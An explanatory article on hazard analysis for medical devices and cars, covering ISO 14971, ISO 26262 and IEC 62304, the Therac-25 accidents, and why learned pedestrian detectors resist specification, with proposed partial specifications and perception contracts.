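# Hazard analysis for learned systems in cars and medical devices when behaviour cannot be specified in advance

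## How risk analysis for software works and why it needs a specification

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, engineers work out how a product could hurt someone, and how to prevent it, before the product goes into use. Makers of cars, aircraft, railway signals, chemical plants and medical devices carry it out, mostly under published standards, and regulators or independent assessors often check the results. Engineers first developed the methods for machinery, then extended them to software when it began to do jobs such as braking a car or metering a drug. They kept the assumption that somebody has written down what the product is supposed to do, which had seldom been a problem for machinery.

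A specification is a written statement of what a system or component must do for every input it may meet, precise enough for an engineer to check behaviour against it. A team can write one for the software in a drug pump, but usually not for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, nobody has a complete rule for which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. Cars and hospitals still use learned components, and the makers have to analyse their hazards with methods that engineers devised for software that can be specified.

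In risk analysis, harm means injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car failing to brake for a person or a program wrongly reporting a scan as clear. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk control is any measure that lowers a risk, from a redesign to a warning label, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

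### From hazard to harm in a medical device

Manufacturers of medical devices manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation publishes the US edition, *Medical devices* (2019), which reproduces the ISO text word for word. The manufacturer identifies the hazards of a device, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work throughout the device's life. The same process applies to software sold as a device in its own right. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), encourages makers of AI-enabled devices to use recognised consensus standards, so they start from this process too.

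ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but, according to AAMI's scope clause, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Each company therefore has to set its own levels and defend them.

The standard places two steps between a hazard and harm. A sequence of events leads from the hazard to a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard, and that situation may or may not lead to harm. The probability of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. The split is useful because different people can estimate each probability. For example, engineers can estimate how often a pump runs too fast, and clinicians can estimate what happens to a patient when it does.

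An infusion pump illustrates one row of such an analysis. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) describes the T34, a battery-powered syringe driver that delivers drugs under the skin over 24 hours, often in palliative care. The sample screens in the paper show a maximum rate of 5 ml an hour and a programmed rate of 0.64 ml an hour for 24 hours, or 15.4 ml in total. At the maximum rate, the patient would receive that volume in about three hours. The failure and probabilities in the row below are invented for illustration.

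| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An opioid, delivered faster than the programmed rate |
| Sequence of events | The motor's speed sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller drives the motor to its top rate, and the alarm stays silent |
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives a day's dose in about three hours |
| Harm | Breathing slows or stops, with brain damage or death |
| P1 | 1 in 10,000 infusions (sensor sticks) × 1 in 10 (alarm silent) = 1 in 100,000 |
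| P2 | 1 in 20, because over three hours a carer will usually notice the drowsiness |
| Probability of harm | 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 20 = 1 in 2,000,000 infusions |

If hospitals run a million such infusions a year, the risk in this row amounts to one death or grave injury every two years. The company compares that rate with its own criterion. Suppose it decides the risk is too high and adds a separate circuit that cuts power to the motor when the plunger moves too fast. If the circuit fails to act once in a hundred times, P1 drops to 1 in 10 million and the probability of harm to 1 in 200 million. The residual risk is this new probability of harm combined with the severity.

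Most of the entries in the table depend on the specification, though it hardly appears there. "Faster than the programmed rate" has a meaning because the specification requires the pump to deliver 0.64 ml an hour when the screen shows 0.64. The 1 in 10,000 figure for the sensor would come from records of wrong readings, and whoever kept those records had to know the correct readings.

### Rating a hazard in a car

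Carmakers use a different procedure, set out in ISO 26262, the automotive standard for functional safety. This standard covers harm from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from systems in which nothing has malfunctioned. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the steps in ISO 26262. First, a team carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to find and rate the vehicle's hazards. For each hazard, the team writes a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement to mitigate it. The team then refines the goals into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements.

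The HARA starts from an item definition, which describes what the function under study does, what it connects to, and where and how drivers will use it. The team lists the ways the function could misbehave, pairs each with driving situations, and rates every pairing for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones that a person may not survive). Exposure measures how often the driving situation arises and runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm.

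A lookup table then turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). If none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough.

Suppose a car's brake controller, which can apply the brakes without the driver, brakes at full force on a motorway for no reason. A following lorry could hit the car at high speed, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their running time on motorways, so exposure is E4. The driver cannot release the brakes and the driver behind has perhaps a second to react, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives the hazard ASIL D. The safety goal might be that the car shall not brake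 harder than a stated limit unless the driver or a valid emergency request calls for it.

These ratings are illustrative, and a second team could choose others. If it counted only the time with another vehicle close behind, it might choose E3, which would give ASIL C. A design change can also change the result. If hardware limits unrequested braking to a short, mild pulse, the first team could argue for S2 and C2, which would lower the sum to 8 and give ASIL B.

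This rating does not include an estimate of how likely the brake software is to go wrong. Exposure measures how often the car is on a motorway. The standard deals with software faults by requiring rigorous development, on the principle, as Salay and Czarnecki put it, that if software is developed with adequate rigour, the residual risk from its failure will be acceptable. The rigour required depends on the ASIL. They count 83 software methods in the standard, including coding rules, design reviews and kinds of test, and how strongly the standard recommends each one also depends on the ASIL.

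Much of this rigour consists of comparing documents with each other, and finally with the running program. Engineers draw the process as a V. Going down the left side, they refine requirements into designs and code, checking each refinement against the level above. Going up the right side, they test each level against what they wrote on the left. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the left side is based on the assumption that a component's safety requirements are completely specified.

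The process ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the automotive form, it contains the hazards, the safety goals, the steps that refine each goal into software requirements, and the test results showing that the software meets those requirements. It must also include an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. A reader should be able to trace any piece of code back to the injury it helps to prevent. If a component has no specification, the reader cannot trace through that component, however good the evidence for the steps before and after it.

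### Three methods for finding causes

Both standards leave the choice of technique largely to the team, and most teams draw on the same small stock.

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works upward from the parts. The team lists every part and its function, asks how the part could fail to perform that function, and traces each failure, one at a time, to its effect on the whole product. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to rank the failures. For the pump's speed sensor, the function might be "report motor speed to within 2 per cent", the failure mode "reading stuck low" and the effect "motor runs at top rate"; scores of 9, 2 and 6 would give 108. Without a statement of intended behaviour, the team can't fill in the function, or the failure mode that depends on it. *Machine Learning in Certified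 Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aerospace, rail and car industries, likewise defines a failure as a situation in which the system no longer performs its intended function. For a learned detector, a team can still write "misses a pedestrian", but it can't specify which misses count as failures, such as whether to include missing a person 200 metres away or one with only a hand showing behind a van.

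Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with a hazard at the top, such as "patient receives overdose", and identifies its direct causes, then the causes of each of those, until every branch ends in a basic event that the analyst can quantify. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough, and for rare events the analyst adds their probabilities. P1 for the pump came from a small tree of this kind, in which an AND gate joined a stuck sensor and a silent alarm. The top of a fault tree requires only knowledge of the product and its use, but at the bottom the analyst must enter a probability for "the component gives the wrong output". Failure statistics provide this for a resistor, but nobody can count the wrong outputs of software without a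 specification that defines which outputs are wrong.

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, came out of the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant or a design section by section, writes down the design intent of each section, and applies a fixed list of guide words to it: no, more, less, reverse, other than, early, late. At the pump's outlet, "more flow" leads to the row in the table above, "no flow" to a patient in pain, and "reverse flow" to blood in the line. The team then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. In a HAZOP of a learned system, the design intent is the entry that stays blank. Guide words produce sensible prompts for a pedestrian detector ("no" gives a person whom the detector does not report), but each deviation is a deviation from the intent, and an intent of "detect pedestrians" restates the purpose without settling any hard case.

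### Software that fails to behave "as specified"

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, classifies software by the worst injury it could contribute to. In the first edition, from 2006, software belongs to class A if no injury or damage to health is possible, class B if a non-serious injury is possible, and class C if death or serious injury is possible. The class determines how much of the development process a manufacturer must carry out and document.

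Under that edition, if a hazard could arise because the software fails to behave "as specified", the manufacturer must assume that the failure will happen, with a probability of 100 per cent. This is reasonable because software does not wear out the way a sensor does, where testing a thousand units gives a failure rate. A software fault is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure when a particular input occurs, and how often that input will occur in use is generally unknown.

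Suppose the fault in the pump example lies in the controller's software instead of the sensor. The probability of the software failure is then taken to be 1, and the alarm doesn't count as protection because the same software runs it. Only the separate circuit can prevent a three-hour overdose. It fails once in a hundred times, so P1 is 1 in 100 and the probability of harm is 1 in 2,000 per infusion. Nobody believes this figure as a forecast, but because of it the manufacturer has to rely on protection outside the software and develop the software with the care that its class demands.

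A 2015 amendment changed how manufacturers determine the software's class. Under the 2006 text, only a hardware risk control could lower the class, and only by one. Manufacturers still assume that the software will fail, but they now first take into account any risk control outside the software system, which may be hardware, a separate software system or a clinical procedure. They then classify the software by whether an unacceptable risk remains and how serious the injury could be. Software can fall into class A if these external controls make the risk acceptable.

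Under the rule, manufacturers assume the worst about whether the code meets its specification, but not about whether the specification is safe. Software can do exactly what its specification demands and still hurt someone, and the 2006 wording does not count that as a failure. ISO 14971 does cover this case, because it requires manufacturers to look for hazards in normal operation as well as in fault conditions. But they have to find such hazards by thinking about the patient and the ward, since comparing the code with the specification won't reveal them.

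### When the specification is missing or wrong

The best-documented example of a safety analysis that excluded software errors is that of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Earlier models had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL gave many of their duties to software on the Therac-25. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), AECL produced a fault tree for the machine in March 1983. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, excluded any that remained, and assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number in its report.

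Eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines went into service, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Two of these patients were treated at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and both died of their overdoses. In each case, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she finished editing within that time, one part of the program did not register the change while another part acted on it, and the machine fired with mismatched settings. The first Tyler patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second.

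An FDA reviewer who studied AECL's papers in 1986 complained of "an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications and a software test plan." A specification might not have saved the patients, since Leveson and Turner treat the fault as a coding error, and programmers make timing errors of this kind even with good documents. But a requirement such as "when the operator changes the mode, every setting shall follow" would have given the analysts of 1983 a statement to negate and the testers a behaviour to check. Without it, the analysts had only a box labelled "wrong mode" and a number assigned to it.

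AECL did a second safety analysis after the accidents. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the same article, describes how it combined an FMEA, fault trees and a code inspection. This time the fault trees included software, with a generic failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every software event. According to the sidebar, using one figure for all software errors is like using one failure rate for every possible failure of a car, but the trees were still useful because they showed which combinations of failures led to an overdose, whatever rate was assigned to software. The analysis recommended ten hardware changes. The most important were interlocks independent of the computer for electron scanning and energy selection, two functions whose code was too complex for inspection to give much confidence in it.

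Coding errors played a part in the Therac-25 accidents, which is unusual. Leveson and Turner judge that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle environmental conditions or system states. They give no count, but the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has one for industrial control systems. HSE's guide *Out of control* (2003) is based on case studies of incidents. A trade-press notice of the guide, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the breakdown of 34 incidents by primary cause. The incident counts below are calculated from the percentages in that notice.

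| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

These widely cited percentages deserve some caution because they come from only 34 incidents. The sample was not random, since HSE wanted cases showing that people could have prevented obvious defects, and the analysis dates from the first edition in 1995. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate what share of today's failures begins in the specification. Like Leveson and Turner's judgement, they do support the weaker claim that a system can match its specification perfectly and still be dangerous, and that this happens often enough to matter.

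O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the industrial accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm with an inadequate specification. A plant took firefighting water from a supply line, and a low-pressure alarm warned the staff when they needed to arrange another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available. An FMEA of the alarm would have found nothing wrong, but a HAZOP might have caught the problem if someone had asked about "no flow" as well as "less pressure".

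### What a change does to a finished analysis

A fifth of the HSE incidents began with changes after commissioning. Suppose the pump's manufacturer raises the maximum rate from 5 to 20 ml an hour so that hospitals can use it for another drug. No part has changed for the worse, and the row in the table still looks sound. But a stuck sensor now empties the syringe in 46 minutes instead of three hours. The carer has much less time to notice the drowsiness, so P2 is no longer 1 in 20. If the separate circuit still trips at 6 ml an hour, it will stop the pump during legitimate use, but if the engineers raise the threshold above 20, it will no longer protect the opioid patient. Changing one number in the specification therefore invalidates two probabilities and a risk control, and no document lists any of them next to that number.

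Engineers link each requirement to the hazard behind it and to the tests that check it. After a change, they follow the links in both directions, redo the rows of the hazard analysis they lead to and repeat the tests. They also have to ask whether the change has created a hazard that no row covers, and the links don't help with that.

Operators had complained that entering treatment data took too long, so before the first Therac-25 went into a hospital, AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key several times in quick succession. Leveson and Turner report that this change figured in several of the accidents. They recommend that designers record the reasons for their decisions so that a later change does not accidentally undo a safeguard. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL altered the switches that sense the position of the machine's turntable. It claimed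 that this improved the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude, but conceded that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Four more patients received overdoses after that change. The FDA later insisted that AECL repeat rigorous testing after every software change.

### What a team can list early, and what it cannot

Safety engineers fairly object that analysis always begins before the specification is final, and is supposed to. A HARA takes place at the concept stage, before any software requirements exist, and engineers derive the software's safety requirements from its results. Hazard analysis therefore cannot depend on a finished specification.

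The objection is right about hazards of the whole product, which follow from the product's purpose and surroundings. A car may fail to brake for a person or brake when nothing is there, and a pump may deliver too much or too little. A team can list these hazards in the first week and rate their severity without knowing how the software works or whether it was programmed or trained.

To turn "the car shall not fail to brake for a person" into a requirement on the component that detects people, a team must state what that component has to do, for which inputs and how reliably. In conventional development, this requirement is unwritten in the first week and complete some months later, because engineers write the specification in between. With a learned component, the team has the same early list, but months later the requirement is still unwritten or gives only an average performance figure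 over some test data. The objection explains why the analysis can begin but gives no reason to think that it can be finished.

One way around the gap is a hardware interlock, whose designer needs to know the product-level hazard (a high-current beam without the right equipment in its path) but not the faults in the software. The older Therac-20 also had the Tyler bug, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug only tripped fuses and breakers. In January 1987, a different software fault gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, an overdose. An AECL quality assurance manager later said that the changes planned after Tyler, which had not yet been installed, would have prevented it. In September 1985, before four of the six accidents, an independent consultant had recommended a separate check on the turntable's position.

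This protection works only if the safeguard is independent of the software it guards against and something senses the dangerous state directly. Leveson observes in the thirty-year retrospective *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them. A switch can register a turntable's position, and a simple circuit can measure a plunger's speed. No such switch exists for detecting a person in the road, which is why the car has a learned detector.

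## A pedestrian detector measured against ISO 26262

A pedestrian detector locates people in images from a car's camera. Most are neural networks trained on photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) went through all ten parts of the automotive standard's first edition and found five places where a learned component needs different treatment from ordinary software.

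Two of these concern hazards and failures. ISO 26262 recognises only hazards caused by a malfunction, but a driver who overestimates the car's abilities may stop watching the road, which is dangerous even when everything works. Salay and colleagues would widen the definition to include this. They are less worried about failures. They argue that a training fault can only raise the network's error rate, so the network fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, and the standard's failure analysis applies unchanged. They are right about how the network fails, but an analyst studying a detector can identify wrong outputs only by comparing them with the boxes annotators drew.

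The other three places are the missing specification, the use of a single network for the whole driving task, and the many required methods that make sense only for program code.

### Where the refinement stops

Spanfelner and colleagues assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems in 2012. Salay and colleagues credit them with pointing out that the left side of the V model depends on a complete specification.

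A brake controller's safety requirement can be refined until it is measurable. "The car shall brake when asked" becomes a pressure, a tolerance and a time limit, and a tester with a gauge can check whether the controller met them. For the detector, "the car shall not fail to brake for a person" becomes "report every pedestrian within 50 metres", but refining that further would require stating which images contain a pedestrian. The three researchers ask "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?", which neither they nor anyone else can answer.

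The developers' training set pairs inputs with the right outputs, but it is not a specification, because a specification covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose two networks both reproduce the labels of a million training photographs perfectly, but one of them fails to report a man carrying a mattress. If no photograph shows such a man, both networks conform equally well to the training set.

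The training photographs may also be unsuitable. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data contain few examples of them. If one street photograph in 100,000 shows somebody lying in the road, a million photographs contain about ten such scenes. A network can also learn accidental details of its training photographs, and the streets where the car drives may slowly change until they no longer resemble those photographs.

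Training also does not count as verification. Salay and Czarnecki describe a trained model as "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Training fits the model to that set, so their agreement gives no independent evidence that the model is correct. Retraining can also produce a network with a quite different internal structure, even from the same data, so engineers cannot simply reuse the previous safety assessment.

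The way ISO 26262 handles errors makes these problems worse. Engineers accept a very low rate of hardware failure because they cannot eliminate random failures. They can eliminate every software error they know about, so the standard treats each failed software test as serious and requires someone to assess it. If a detector missed 2 per cent of the 50,000 pedestrians in a test set, its developers would have to assess a thousand failures, and they could not correct them one by one as a programmer would.

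### How many of the required methods still work

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the standard, eight fewer than the later report did, and 34 of them apply to individual components. They judged whether each of the 34 could be used on a learned component unchanged, after adaptation, or not at all. Fault injection works unchanged, since a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues read through the design together, needs adapting because nobody can read a neural network that way. About 40 per cent of the techniques do not apply at all, such as a rule against using one variable name for two purposes, which has no counterpart in a network. Many highly recommended techniques still apply, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

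In the 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki separated two reasons why methods stop working: the lack of a specification, and the fact that people cannot interpret the trained model. For each ASIL *a* they calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here C(m) is 1 if method *m* remains usable and 0 otherwise, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. For example, if two methods are highly recommended and one is recommended, and only one of the highly recommended methods remains usable, the score is 2/5, or 0.40. The scores were then averaged over the four ASILs.

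| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector built as a deep network has both problems. The table has no row for that case, but a method usable under both problems must be usable under each, so the combined score can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores are two researchers' judgements of the weighted share of methods that remain usable. They don't measure how much less safe the product is, but they show that better tools for interpreting networks would not be enough, because about half the methods would still be unusable without a specification.

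### What the two analyses recommend

Salay and Czarnecki would first ask whether the component has to be learned. If engineers can completely specify the safety requirement, they should program the component instead. They can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters", because lidar or radar with conventional signal processing can find solid objects without classifying them. The second requirement is also stronger, since a car that avoids all obstacles avoids all pedestrians.

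This substitution works in the last moment before a collision but less well earlier. If an object has been classified as a person, the planner can allow for sudden changes of direction and slow the car in good time. And if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it matters which is a pedestrian. The report makes both points and proposes keeping the programmed obstacle detector as a safety envelope, with the learned detector choosing among actions inside it.

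Where learning is unavoidable, Salay and colleagues would replace the complete specification with the strongest partial specification the team can write and a set of requirements on the data. The data would include more examples of the riskier inputs, so that the error rate is lowest where an error does most harm. They doubt that better data alone could bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they also call for redundancy, such as several recognisers with different models and training sets. If the recognisers disagree, the car can detect that one of them is wrong.

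They also advise that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate components to which a team could assign requirements. Finally, they recommend that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make a program clearer, and a developer of networks could at least try to satisfy a requirement to "use accepted techniques that increase clarity."

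### Whether perception can be specified at all

Salay and colleagues report another, more radical suggestion from Spanfelner's group, that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", in which case nobody will ever fill the gap.

"Pedestrian" is a human category, and psychological evidence suggests that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples. The obvious rule is that a pedestrian is an upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. This excludes a wheelchair user and a child half hidden by a parked car, but includes a mannequin in a shop window. Each exception added to the rule will have exceptions of its own. The rule's terms are also no easier to define than "pedestrian", since nobody can specify which pixels are a leg. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. More fundamentally, a mannequin and a person standing still can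 produce the same image, so no rule in any language can always get the right answer from the image alone.

If the claim is true, it affects testing as well as the design documents. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) note in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that a perception system that cannot be fully specified cannot be fully verified either, so testing it is generally incomplete.

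Although the argument rules out a complete rule that leads from pixels to "pedestrian", engineers can still build a safety case from statements about the detector that they can check and that together show the risk is acceptable. Researchers have proposed several kinds of these statements.

### Requirements on the task and the data

Salay and colleagues accept that a team can state "identify pedestrians" as a high-level requirement, trace it to the hazard, and then specify the data in detail. For example, a team could require 5,000 images of wheelchair users, a fifth of them taken at night, and check this by counting. The team uses coverage of the possible inputs as a proxy for completeness, as engineers do when they choose test cases for ordinary software.

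*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) adds the state of the camera to the requirement. In its example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under every condition in a table. Each row combines things that degrade an image, such as a scratched lens, an obstruction or a camera knocked out of position. A tester can reproduce a row and check whether the detector still meets the requirement.

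The tables for the five groups of camera problems have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. If any row of one group could occur with any row of the others, there would be about 81 million combinations. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical ones to future work, and it leaves out corner cases such as reflections that make an object appear twice. It is a position paper and does not test a detector against the tables. Even a complete table would describe only the conditions, and somebody would still have to decide who in the picture is a pedestrian.

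### Properties that every pedestrian has

A partial specification constrains the detector's answers without determining all of them. Salay and Czarnecki write the detector as a function F that gives "yes" or "no" for each image I, and describe three useful kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | If F(I) = yes, then I satisfies the condition | The object is less than 8 feet tall |
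| Sufficient condition | If I satisfies the condition, then F(I) = yes | The object stands upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head |
| Invariant | F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I and a given change g | Moving the picture one pixel to the right does not change the answer |

Such constraints apply to images nobody has collected, which is their great advantage over a training set. Developers can build them into training, check the finished network against them, or have a monitor in the car reject outputs that break them.

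The later report's height rule is easy to check with a sensor that measures size. The rule isn't quite true, since the tallest man on record stood 8 feet 11 inches, and the report claims only that it holds with high likelihood. The 2017 paper had set the limit at 9 feet. A bigger drawback is that a necessary condition catches only false alarms. It stops the car from braking for a lamp post that the detector took for a person, but it can't reveal a person the detector missed. A sufficient condition could, but checking it means finding legs and arms in the image, which brings back the grounding problem.

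Invariants let a tester find errors without defining a pedestrian. For example, if the detector finds a woman in a clear picture, it should still find her after software adds light snow. But a detector that misses her in both pictures satisfies this invariant. Invariants also need limits, because enough snow would hide her from anyone, and repeatedly shifting the picture one pixel to the right would eventually move her out of the frame.

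### Human sight as the yardstick

One way to set such limits is to take human performance as the baseline, as Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and others do in *If a human can see it, so should your system* (2022). Under their approach, a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's either. Suppose experimenters add more and more snow to street photographs, and volunteers recognise the pedestrians as reliably as before up to a certain density. The detector must then maintain its own performance up to that density. This gives developers a figure to test against, even though nobody has specified what a pedestrian looks like.

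This fits the psychology well. If people define the category, it makes sense to ask them where its boundaries lie. But such a requirement compares an altered image with the original, so a detector that never recognises wheelchair users could still satisfy it. It also sets no standard for conditions in which people see badly. Drivers hit pedestrians in the dark because they did not see them, and a car with lidar or an infrared camera ought to do better. The limit is also measured with volunteers looking at photographs, whereas a driver may have only a second to react, so it may be stricter or looser than the road requires.

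### Bounding the error that the controller can tolerate

A perception contract starts instead with the controller that uses the output. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop behind a stationary lorry, and its controller brakes once the estimated gap is 30 metres or less. Ignoring reaction time, the estimate can be up to 5 metres too long without causing a collision. The engineer can derive this requirement on the perception system without specifying what a lorry looks like.

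Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, e the environment (fog, rain, darkness), and h(x, e) what the perception system reports. Let R be a set of safe states in which the car can always remain if its controller acts correctly. A perception contract M assigns to each state x a set of permitted reports, M(x), and has to satisfy two conditions:

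- Conformance: for every state in R and every environment considered, the actual report h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state in R, whichever permitted report the controller receives, its action keeps the car in R.

In the lorry example, M(x) contains every estimate up to 5 metres above the true gap. If both conditions hold, a car that starts in R stays there.

Miao and colleagues list earlier work that used contracts to verify a camera-based lane-keeping system, the automated landing of a drone, and drones flying in formation. In the lane-keeping case, program analysis established correctness, but conformance rested on recorded data. The weak point of the whole approach is that the proof of the car's safety assumes the network's errors stay within bounds, which can again be checked only by sampling.

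Their own paper uses a contract while the car is moving. The car doesn't know its true state, so the method uses the contract to find all the states that could have produced the current report, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. They prove that this keeps the car in R, provided that conformance holds. They then simulated a car following another along a lane, with three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers, making 54 combinations. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With two ordinary networks doing the perceiving, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased travel time by 2.8 per cent.

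Conformance had failed in the 12 runs that the safeguard did not rescue. The researchers had learned the backward contract from data, using a neural network that returns a range of answers, and on test data the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The safeguard therefore contains a learned component that also lacks a specification. None of these results concern pedestrians. A contract suits quantities such as distance or lane position, where a small error has a meaning, but it is harder to define a tolerable error when the detector misses a person entirely.

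### What engineers say about writing requirements

For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants, recruited mainly through the Swedish car industry, included engineers, product owners and data scientists. Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in every interview, and 17 of the 19 participants discussed it.

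Most of what the participants described agrees with the 2017 analysis. Conventional methods work for the upper levels and the programmed parts, but not for the learned component. One participant rejected the V-model outright because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements." Others could estimate how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes to achieve that accuracy. One asked whether recognising 99 per cent of the boxes was enough. Another, who worked on image quality, could easily measure sharpness but found that its effect on a network's performance was "not at all linear".

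Engineers instead use scenarios and the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which a driving system is designed to work. They begin with rough requirements, test them in simulation or on the road, and refine them as they learn how the car ought to behave. If the detector does badly in one part of the ODD, such as snow at night, they collect more images in those conditions. But participants doubted they could ever show that they had covered enough variation, for instance enough different children.

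The labels are also less reliable than they look. Annotators disagree about which lane a car is in while it is changing lanes, and they may mark people less accurately on a rainy night. Such errors end up in both the training and test data, where they can make a wrong answer count as right.

The requirements that engineers do write also go out of date. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. It defines requirements debt as requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or outdated and will have to be fixed later at greater cost. The paper describes semantic drift, in which a retrained network no longer does what the documents say, and a backlog of validation when software updates arrive faster than teams can check them. Safety evidence also falls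 behind. If a supplier changes a camera's resolution, for example, the team has to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors' data, and may put off doing so.

Both studies rely on interviewees' accounts, from small samples centred on Sweden. Neither measured how often a poor requirement led to a dangerous fault, and the later one doesn't establish how large the debt is. Still, they are good evidence that the difficulty exists in companies as well as in theory, and that a team that managed to write a specification would have to keep rewriting it.

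### When the rating is "no safety process needed"

All of this assumes that the detector's requirement has an ASIL. Many perception components have none because the HARA rated the hazard QM (quality management). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such components can still cause hazards. All four authors work at Qualcomm, which supplies chips and software for driver assistance.

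The paper's example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. A learned component decides whether the car is on one. Suppose it mistakes a similar road close to a motorway for the motorway itself. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly computed path out of its lane and hits something, although nothing has broken. The paper rates the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and give QM. It adds that the driver remains responsible for the car, so the HARA produces no safety requirement.

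Under the companion standard, ISO 21448, the same S2 and C2 ratings lead to a different result. Both are above zero, so the team has to assess the residual risk, however rarely the situation arises. The argument is sound about the two procedures, and it exposes the bad habit of reading QM as "harmless". It doesn't establish that the danger in this example is large, because the paper assumes that the residual risk exceeds the acceptable level and offers no crash data.

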